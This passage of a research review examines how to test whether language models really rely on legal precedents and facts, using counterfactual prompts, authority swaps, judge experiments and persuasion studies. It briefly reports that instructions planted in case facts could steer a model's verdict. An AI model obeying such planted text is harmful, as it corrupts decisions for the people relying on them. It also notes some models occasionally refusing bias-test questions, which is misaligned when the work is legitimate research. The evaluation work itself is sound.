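Before concluding that a model compares cases, researchers need to test it on the same new case with at least four prompts: one with no precedent, one with an unrelated precedent, one with a relevant precedent, and one with the relevant precedent but its outcome reversed.

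Reversing a precedent's outcome often should not reverse the answer in the new case. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures (F6) and the defendant knew that the information was confidential (F21). The table compares a language model that copies outcomes with one that correctly applies the result model from the first section. "Usual answer" means the answer the language model gives without a precedent.

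| Precedent supplied | Model that copies | Model that compares |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usual answer | Usual answer |
| Dispute about a late delivery, plaintiff won | Plaintiff | Usual answer |
| F6 only, plaintiff won | Plaintiff | Plaintiff |
| F6 only, defendant won | Defendant | Usual answer |
| F6 and F21, defendant won | Defendant | Defendant |

In the fourth row, the new plaintiff has an advantage that the earlier one lacked, so the precedent does not force a decision for the defendant. A model that switches its answer to the defendant in that row may be copying. In the last row, the two cases have the same factors, so both models should find for the defendant. A study that included only this reversal could not tell the two models apart.

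If a researcher reverses a real judgment by changing only its last line, the court's reasoning will still support the original result. A model might also recognise a well-known case and ignore the edit. Invented cases avoid both problems.

Wu and colleagues, Wiratunga and colleagues, and Nigam and colleagues compared prompts with and without precedents, but none tested an unrelated precedent or a reversed one. Chen and Zhang used written rules as their main comparison. They also calculated the results if the program accepted every retrieved case, which is a useful check on whether the model's selection adds anything to the search.

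*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) comes closer to the full set of controls. It measures the effects of past requests' recorded outcomes and facts separately, using refund, warranty and claim requests that a model decides under a company's written policy. The requests were close calls for one of the three models tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The recorded outcomes of similar past requests made all three models more likely to decide the same way. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of those requests pushed the decision the other way.

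Contrast may explain the push. If a company approved an earlier refund for a customer with a receipt and an unopened box, a new customer with only a receipt may look less deserving by comparison. The word "approved" would then favour the new customer, but the facts of the earlier case would count against her.

The recorded outcomes of past requests shifted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's decisions by tens of percentage points when those requests were close variants of the new one, and by much less when they were close variants of a different request under the same policy. This does not prove that the model copied the outcomes, because a model that compares cases would also give more weight to closer precedents. The study's warning about wrong records applies either way, since a system that follows a mistaken past decision will repeat the mistake.

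If the outcomes and facts of precedents have opposing effects, adding precedents in simpler experiments could strongly affect individual decisions yet leave average accuracy almost unchanged. The flat results for Indian appeals are therefore not evidence that the model ignored the precedents.

### Letting a program apply the precedents

A developer can limit copying by having the language model read the cases and a conventional program work out the result. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on invented credit-card applications. The new application is a list of factors, but the past ones are ordinary text, so nobody has to label them in advance.

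A language model does two things with each past case. It judges whether the new application's factors cover everything in the past case and, if so, identifies which of those factors the past case contains. A program then applies the following rules:

- A past case applies only if the new case has all of its factors.
- There is a default outcome, either refusal or approval, which a past case with the opposite outcome can challenge.
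- A past case can also challenge another past case with the opposite outcome if it has all of that case's factors and at least one more. (If two challengers have the same outcome and one contains all the factors of the other, only the shorter one counts.)
- The default stands if nothing challenges it or if other cases defeat every challenger.

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues illustrate the rules with three applicants:

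| Applicant | Factors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Past case 1 | Limited credit history | Refused |
| Past case 2 | Limited credit history, insufficient income, long and stable employment | Approved |
| New case | Limited credit history, good relationship with the bank | Undecided |

Case 1 applies because the new applicant also has a limited credit history. Case 2 does not, because nothing indicates that the new applicant has an insufficient income or stable employment. If the default is refusal, no applicable case challenges it, and the bank refuses the application. If the default is approval, case 1 challenges it. Case 2 could have defeated case 1, but it doesn't apply, so the bank again refuses.

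If the new applicant also had an insufficient income and stable employment, case 2 would apply and defeat case 1. The bank would then approve the application under either default.

These rules are stricter than the result model in one way. A good relationship with the bank favours the applicant, and the applicant in case 1 did not have one. Under the result model, this difference distinguishes the two cases, so the bank could decide either way. The program ignores which side a factor favours and refuses the application, even though the earlier decision never considered such a relationship.

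### Why the hybrid did better with more factors

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' experiment used ten factors, five for the applicant and five against. A language model wrote a short story for almost every combination. Each of the 50 test sets used between six and ten factors and contained ten past cases and five new ones. The researchers assigned outcomes to the past cases themselves, but always approved applicants with only good factors and refused those with only bad ones.

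They compared the hybrid with two versions of a single prompt containing all the cases. In one version they asked only for the most likely outcome, and in the other they also explained the rules. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged over the two defaults. The last row is an estimate for a program that ignores the cases and always gives the opposite of the default.

| Method | 6 factors | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
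|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 57% | 66% | 54% | 48% | 49% |
| Single prompt with rules | 59% | 65% | 50% | 26% | 36% |
| Hybrid | 35% | 45% | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| Always the opposite of the default | 27% | 48% | 74% | 94% | Almost 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite produced a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But they report that the models tended to judge irrelevant past cases relevant, and this bias can explain most of the pattern.

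If a past case is drawn at random from all combinations of ten factors, the probability that it applies to a new case with n factors is 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰. This is about 6% for six factors, 25% for eight, and 100% for ten. A model that accepts most inapplicable past cases will therefore make many such mistakes when the new case has six factors, but none when it has ten, because every past case then applies.

The same calculation explains the last row of the table. If refusals and approvals are equally common, the chance that at least one of the ten past cases applies and goes against the default is

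1 − (1 − 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ / 2)¹⁰

This is slightly higher than the chance that the default fails, because a challenger can itself be defeated, though that seldom happens with so few past cases. With ten factors, the right answer is almost always the opposite of the default. The hybrid's scores are close to those of a program that always answers with the opposite of the default, so they are weak evidence that the hybrid read the cases accurately. With six factors, always giving the default would be right about 73% of the time, well above the accuracy of all three methods.

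The single prompts had a different problem. With ten factors and a single prompt that left out the rules, Gemini scored 0% when the default was refusal and 90% when it was approval. Since the right answer was almost always the opposite of the default, the model must have refused nearly every application. Refusal is understandable for an applicant with missed payments and an insufficient income, but the correct answer in this test doesn't depend on whether a factor is good or bad. Even when the prompt explained the rules and told the models to ignore whether factors were good or bad, they sometimes still counted the good and bad ones.

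The comparison also favours the hybrid because its last step is the procedure that produced the answer key. The hybrid would therefore score 100% if the language model identified the factors in every case correctly. In practice, the model identified them correctly only about 80% of the time, even in past cases that did apply.

A fairer test would choose the past cases so that the default stood in half of the new ones, however many factors they had. Real disputes would be harder, because the invented applications are short and have no conflicting evidence, and a loan officer does not have to follow earlier decisions as a court does. The hybrid would still have a practical advantage there, because a lawyer could see which precedents the model had marked as applicable and correct a mistake before the program worked out the result.

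## Testing whether precedents and relevant facts drive the decision

Suppose a model decides that a drink recipe is a trade secret and cites *Mason*, the Lynchburg Lemonade case. Even if the decision is right and *Mason* supports it, the model might have found for the plaintiff anyway, perhaps because the defendant behaved badly, and added the citation afterwards. Its written reasons could look the same whether or not *Mason* affected the decision.

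An evaluator can test whether a precedent or fact drives a model's decision by making a controlled change of the kind described earlier, such as removing *Mason*. If the model still finds for the plaintiff, it did not need *Mason* to reach that result. But the plaintiff's other evidence may be strong enough to win without a precedent, in which case a good judge would also give the same answer both times. An unchanged answer therefore counts against a model only if the edit should have altered the result.

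The same method can test how a model uses facts. Changing a legally relevant fact should sometimes change the decision, but changing an irrelevant one, such as the plaintiff's home town, never should.

### One appeal in four versions

Researchers tried this on human judges before language models. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. They varied whether a weak precedent supported the trial court's decision and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions and decided whether to affirm. A judge who simply followed the precedent would affirm when the trial court had followed it and reverse when it had not, regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed.

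The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges affirmed, but they affirmed 45 percentage points more often for one defendant than for the other. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and did not mention the defendant's characteristics, so human judges, too, can give reasons that differ from what influenced them.

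*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that 91 students at elite American law schools did the opposite of the judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran then gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Decision-maker | Effect of the precedent | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Strong |
| 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
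| GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and the two researchers edited. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

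The results for the judges are less certain than they look in the table. There were only 31 judges, so each defendant's rate is based on about 15 of them, and the 45-point difference between the defendants has a margin of error of roughly 30 points either way. The comparison between precedents has a similar margin, so the experiment could easily have missed a precedent effect of 20 points.

A larger experiment makes a strong precedent effect less likely, at least in this kind of case. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal with one of three precedents, which disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. About 100 judges received each precedent, and the experiment showed no precedent effect.

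The idea that judges generally respond to sympathy has less support. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges up to 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy. They also found at best weak evidence that the applicable law affected the decisions.

Posner later compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human judges on that accident case, in which the court must first decide which state's law applies. Some judges had to use a fixed rule and others a more flexible standard. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described the results. The judges reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors, while the AI applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes. Perfect consistency is clearly good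 under a fixed rule, but it is harder to call every different answer a mistake under a flexible standard, where reasonable lawyers may disagree.

### Fidelity to law or missing judgement

These results could mean that GPT-4o decided the case as the law requires a judge to. The original experiment treated the defendant's characteristics as legally irrelevant, and a convicted person should not lose an appeal for being unpleasant. The judges' silence about the defendant supports this reading, because at least some of them could have mentioned sympathy if they thought it was a proper reason for their decisions.

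Posner and Saran prefer to read the judges' apparent weakness as a strength. Judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result, and GPT-4o apparently could not. Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided much as the students did and few people think students make better judges than professionals.

The comparison with students is weak evidence for that conclusion. Experienced judges are better than students at running a trial or assessing a witness, but the experiment tested neither skill. Judges could be better overall and still be more prone to a particular bias. The car accident case also fits the argument poorly, because the judges departed from the law without any sign that sympathy was the reason.

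A judge can also follow a precedent and object to it. In Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U*, a column about *Judge AI*, the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton says that if the law compels a bad result she will "hold my nose and do it". She might then add a footnote explaining why she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. An experiment that records only whether the judge affirmed would miss such an objection.

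Under both readings, GPT-4o followed the precedent because it applied to the facts. But a model that copies outcomes, like the one in the previous section, would also affirm when the precedent supported the trial court and reverse when it did not. The precedent was weak, so a careful judge might have found grounds to distinguish it. To separate copying from comparison, researchers could add a version of the appeal with a new fact that gives a good legal reason to depart from the precedent. A model that compares the facts could then depart from it, while one that copies outcomes would still follow it.

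Using more than one case would also help. Running the same appeal many times shows how consistent a model is on that appeal, but not how it would treat another one. GPT-4o's training data may also have included accounts of the experiment, since Spamann and Klöhn published it in 2016.

Other tests suggest that irrelevant facts can influence models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) used short invented cases to test for two biases found in people. In the halo effect, something like a defendant's high social status affects judgements of guilt or punishment. In the virtuous victim effect, people are seen as more moral because someone has wronged them. The models showed a smaller halo effect than people but a larger virtuous victim effect. Results varied between models and between runs, and some models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused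 to answer. Sympathy for a victim may therefore affect a model's decisions even if sympathy for a war crimes defendant does not.

### Swapping the legal authority

*Judge AI* varied the precedent's direction. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) went further with authority swaps, which replace the authority itself but keep the facts fixed. It tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, usually with 30 cases per condition, and instructed the models to reason step by step and name the authority they relied on.

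In one illustration, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model is asked whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In a second prompt, it is given the same facts but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that takes the article into account would probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

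The table shows the main swap for each benchmark. ContractNLI is a collection of confidentiality agreements, and the task is to determine whether an agreement contains a certain obligation.

| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Article 8 became Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
| US Supreme Court | "Criminal procedure" became "economic activity" | 30.0–76.7% |
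| ContractNLI | One contractual obligation became another | 43.3–50.0% |
| CaseHOLD | The cited case's name became "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. The high rate proves little, because for three of the benchmarks the prompt told the model which authority or subject to consider, and the model only had to repeat it.

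Only CaseHOLD involves a precedent. The Supreme Court task is to identify what an opinion is mainly about, and Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that a subject label is not really an authority. In the first three rows, the swap also changes the question, so a model could apply both articles correctly and find a violation of each, or of neither.

A perfect model would therefore leave many verdicts unchanged. In the European Court sample, the Court found a violation of Article 8 in half of the cases. If violations of Article 3 were unrelated to violations of Article 8, the right answer would change in half of the cases, however common Article 3 violations were. The models changed their verdicts in 31% to 59% of cases, so some were below half and some above.

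In ContractNLI, the right answer differed between the two obligations for 12 of the 30 agreements, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 40% of the time. All six models tested changed theirs slightly more often than that. Qwen3-8B, for example, changed 13 verdicts: 8 of the 12 that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that should not have.

### Cases where the answer ought to change

Sadhu and colleagues recognise this problem and also test cases in which the right answer differs between the two authorities. A model that answers correctly under both authorities must change its verdict in each of these cases. The models changed their verdicts in 50% to 67% of the 10 to 12 usable ContractNLI cases.

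Some of the missing changes are ordinary mistakes. If a model is right with probability a on each question, and its errors are independent, its verdict will change when it gets both questions right or both wrong:

expected rate of change = a² + (1 − a)²

A model that guesses would change its verdict half the time, so a rate of 50% doesn't show that it considered the authority. The next table compares the actual rates with those the formula gives, using each model's accuracy on the original sample as an estimate of a.

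| Model | European Court, expected | European Court, actual | Supreme Court, expected | Supreme Court, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 48.1% | 72% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 51.9% | 61% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 53.3% | 87% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50% | 21.4% | 61% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56% | 43.3% | 72% | 66.7% |

All ten actual rates are below the expected ones, and six are lower by more than the 18-point margin for a sample of 30. The models probably gave the same answer to both questions more often than independent mistakes would explain. Llama 3 8B is the clearest example, since even random guessing would have changed its European Court verdicts about half the time.

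This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the headline ranges, but it doesn't show why the verdicts stayed the same. A model may have relied on its general impression of the facts, finding a violation under any article if the story was shocking. Or it may have considered each article but misapplied one. The expected rates are also rough, because they come from a different sample and from only one of the two questions. Sadhu and colleagues could make the test more informative by reporting how often a model got both questions right, since a model that reverses the two correct answers changes its verdict as often as one that gets both right.

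The Supreme Court labels are also a problem because each opinion has only one primary label, even if it concerns more than one subject. An appeal by a company convicted of fixing prices, for example, concerns both criminal procedure and economic activity. Yes is a defensible answer to both questions, but a model that gives it still counts as insensitive to the swap. The models also read only the first 6,000 characters of each opinion, which may not have been enough to tell which subject dominated.

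### Separating the swap from a change of wording

Models sometimes change their answers when nothing important has changed. Sadhu and colleagues measured this by rewording the Article 8 question without altering its meaning, and between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts changed. For each model, this was between 36% and 46% of the rate at which verdicts changed under the real swap in the original sample, so instability could explain a good part of the apparent sensitivity to the authority.

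Another check replaced the authority with an invented one that had no legal standing. This changed between 10.0% and 51.7% of the European Court verdicts and between 26.7% and 43.3% of the Supreme Court verdicts. For the two Qwen3 models, the invented authority changed more European Court verdicts than Article 3 did.

These rates may include reasonable changes as well as instability, because a model could reasonably conclude that nobody can violate a provision that doesn't exist. It would then change its verdict in every case where it had found a violation of Article 8, which is about half the sample. Qwen3-14B's rate of 51.7% could therefore reflect careful reading, instability or both. The rewording test is the better control because no verdict should change.

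Sadhu and colleagues also conclude that larger models do not close the gap between naming an authority and depending on it. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, got 96.7% of the Supreme Court questions right and changed 76.7% of its verdicts. This is not evidence of a failure, because each opinion has one primary label and half of the sample was about criminal procedure, so a perfect model would have changed at least half of its verdicts, and possibly many more. The researchers did not test this model on the cases where the right answers differ, which would have been the fairest check of whether size helps.

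### Replacing only the name of a precedent

In the CaseHOLD test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced only the name of the cited case. They kept the passage that cites it and the five possible holdings, which contain what the model needs to choose an answer. So although answers changed least on CaseHOLD, this result is weaker evidence that models ignore precedents than it seems.

An unchanged answer can be correct, as in the invented trust item from an earlier section. If the cited case is renamed *Doe v. Roe*, the passage still makes the same point about good faith, and the holding that a recipient who paid nothing must return the property still fits, so a lawyer would be wrong to change the answer.

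On this test, a low rate of change is mostly a good result. Qwen3-8B changed none of its 18 usable answers and had the highest accuracy, at 83.3%. Llama 3 8B changed the most, at 21.7%. Models changed their European Court verdicts about as often when only the wording changed, so Llama's answers may just have been unstable.

Sadhu and colleagues accept that the case name may be redundant and call this result only complementary evidence. It shows that models can choose a holding when the case is not identified, as one would expect from the format, but not that they would ignore a precedent whose content mattered.

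A stronger test would change the precedent's content, as with the reversed outcomes in the previous section. If an invented trust case is binding and has the same facts as the new dispute, reversing its outcome and reasons must change the right answer, but changing only the parties' names should not.

### Asking the model what influenced it

It would be much cheaper to ask a model which precedent mattered most. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested this with general questions that a model answered from a set of documents. For each of 200 questions, Llama 3.1 70B named the document whose removal would change its decision most. The researchers then removed each document in turn and measured the change in the probability of a "yes":

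effect of a document = |P(yes without it) − P(yes with all documents)|

For only 26% of the questions, the model correctly named the document that had the largest effect. Guessing would be right 25% of the time with four documents and 10% with ten, so how poor this result is depends on the number of documents. Either way, a lawyer could not rely on such an answer as proof of what drove a decision.

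Removing one document at a time can miss precedents that matter. If two precedents establish the same point, removing either one may not change the decision because the other still supports it. An evaluator would then conclude that neither mattered, although removing both might reverse the result. Lawyers often cite several cases for one point, so a legal version of this test should also remove precedents in groups.

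Sadhu and colleagues also looked for signs of influence inside their models, using the activations at the end of each sentence of reasoning to estimate which verdict the model favoured. They defined the moment of commitment as the first sentence after which the favoured verdict no longer changed, and checked whether the model had named the authority by then.

No model appeared to commit to a decision before naming the authority. However, the models usually named it in their opening sentence, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence. As Sadhu and colleagues point out, the method might therefore have been unable to detect an earlier commitment.

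They also counted how often a model named the authority again at or after the moment of commitment. Llama 3.3 70B did this in only 10% of the Supreme Court cases, although it changed its verdicts in those cases more often than any other model. Repeating an authority's name is evidently not a good sign that a model relies on it. To test for reliance, researchers would need to alter the activations and see whether the verdict changes, as with the factor information that Zhang and Ashley found inside models.

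### Changing the facts of a case

A model's reasons should also change when the relevant facts change. Suppose a customer slips on spilled oil in a shop where the staff had known about the oil for an hour. In a second version, another customer spilled the oil a few seconds before the fall, and the staff didn't know about it. A model that gave the staff's knowledge as a reason for holding the shop liable in the first version should drop that reason in the second. If it doesn't, it is probably repeating a reason common in such cases rather than using the facts it was given.

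Jambula's *FACET* (2026) runs tests of this kind on American tort cases, which concern civil wrongs such as negligence. It changes the facts and checks whether a model updates the factors it gives as reasons. Sadhu and colleagues report that models updated moderately canonical factors but not highly canonical ones, which are the most standard in this area of law. This may be because models name textbook factors whether or not the facts support them.

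That result concerns the stated reasons, which can change separately from the decision. A model might stop mentioning the staff's knowledge and still hold the shop liable, or decide for the shop but repeat the old reason. A full test would record both the decision and the reasons. It would also include an irrelevant edit of about the same length, such as changing the oil to vinegar, to check that the model isn't just reacting to new words.

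### Predictions from irrelevant cues

T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues (2022) found a related problem in older programs trained on past cases to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, they reported that these programs relied heavily on clues that had no legal bearing on the outcome.

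A program could predict many outcomes from the word "represented". About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, meaning the Court had rejected them on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline, without considering whether there was a violation. The dataset still labelled them "no violation". Almost all of these cases began their account of the facts with a standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other cases, this information was in a separate section that the dataset left out.

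The paragraph numbers revealed the same information. In admissible cases, the facts came after the section on procedure, so their numbering started higher. The length of the facts and the state the applicant sued were also associated with the outcome. A program that used these clues could score well on new cases from the same collection but be useless to a lawyer whose client had not yet filed a complaint.

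To remove the clues, T.Y.S.S and colleagues first trained simple programs to find words that predicted the outcome, and an expert on the Court picked out the legally irrelevant ones. The researchers deleted the paragraph numbers. They retrained the prediction program so that its internal representation of a case would make the other clues hard for a second program to recover. This retraining is called adversarial training because the two programs are trained toward opposing goals.

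The evaluation compared the passages that most influenced each prediction with passages that experts had marked as relevant. The retrained programs consistently matched the experts better than the original programs did. This is good evidence that the method helped, though a prediction can depend on the right passage and still rest on a misreading of it.

Deciding what is irrelevant can also be hard. A judge should not find against a state merely because it often loses. But if the Court has ruled that one of that state's laws violates the Convention, the ruling is a relevant precedent for the next complaint about the same law. A program might have learned to associate the state's name with such rulings. Removing the name would prevent an unfair shortcut, but the program would need another way to learn about the precedent.

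Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, look for similar problems in newer language models. They measure how combinations of phrases in a case affect a model's answer, including effects that no single phrase has alone. In one example, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, while Bob hits Charlie with a shovel and causes his death. A model might correctly give "assault" as Andy's offence while relying partly on the phrases about Bob's shovel. The correct answer would hide this error, which could lead to a wrong answer in a similar case where Andy only argued.

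### How far advocates can sway a model judge

Judges also hear arguments, which should affect their decisions to some extent. Hearings would be pointless if arguments never changed a judge's mind, but a judge who always sided with the better speaker would favor whoever could afford one. Some irrelevant influences are deliberate. Sadhu and colleagues found that instructions planted in a case's facts could also steer a model's verdict.

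Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, study ordinary advocacy by having some language models write arguments for each side of a case and others act as judges. Some advocate models are usually more convincing than others. By giving a judge model the same facts with arguments from different advocates, they can measure how far its decision depends on who argued each side.

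In some systems, such as the one in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, described earlier, models play both parties and the judge. If the judge model is easily swayed, a developer could change the outcome just by using a stronger model for the defendant.

Suttle and Lillis use 15 cases in which appeal judges disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They choose split decisions because both sides have a serious argument, whereas in an easy case a good judge should reach the right answer whoever argues it. The disadvantage is that a hard case has no agreed right answer, so a change of verdict is not in itself an improvement or a mistake. It is also unknown how persuadable a judge model should be, although one that always sided with the stronger advocate would clearly be too persuadable.

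Some of the other comparisons have a clearer standard. One reverses the order of the two arguments, which should make no difference to the decision. Others examine whether legal content or rhetorical form has more influence, and compare the judge models' preferences with human experts' assessments of the arguments. A model's decision should depend on the strength of a legal point, not on how impressively it is worded.

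Comparing American and Irish cases tests whether legal knowledge makes a model harder to sway. Models have probably been trained on more American law than Irish law, since more of it is available. The advocates' arguments might therefore influence their decisions less in American cases. But five cases per country is too few for a reliable comparison, because one unusual case would make up a fifth of its group. The models may also have memorized some of the American decisions, which would make them look resistant to argument when they were only recalling the result.

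The case summaries could also affect the results. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the English and Irish summaries from the full judgments, including the dissents, so the facts in them are likely to be those the judges had already found important. A real advocate, by contrast, can also influence a case by choosing which facts to emphasise.

Future researchers could use the same set-up to test directly whether precedents affect the decision. They could keep an advocate's argument almost word for word but replace the precedent it relies on with an invented one that a careful reader could easily distinguish from the case at hand. If the judge model had both opinions in its prompt and sided with that advocate as often as before, it would probably be responding to the advocate's prose rather than the precedent.
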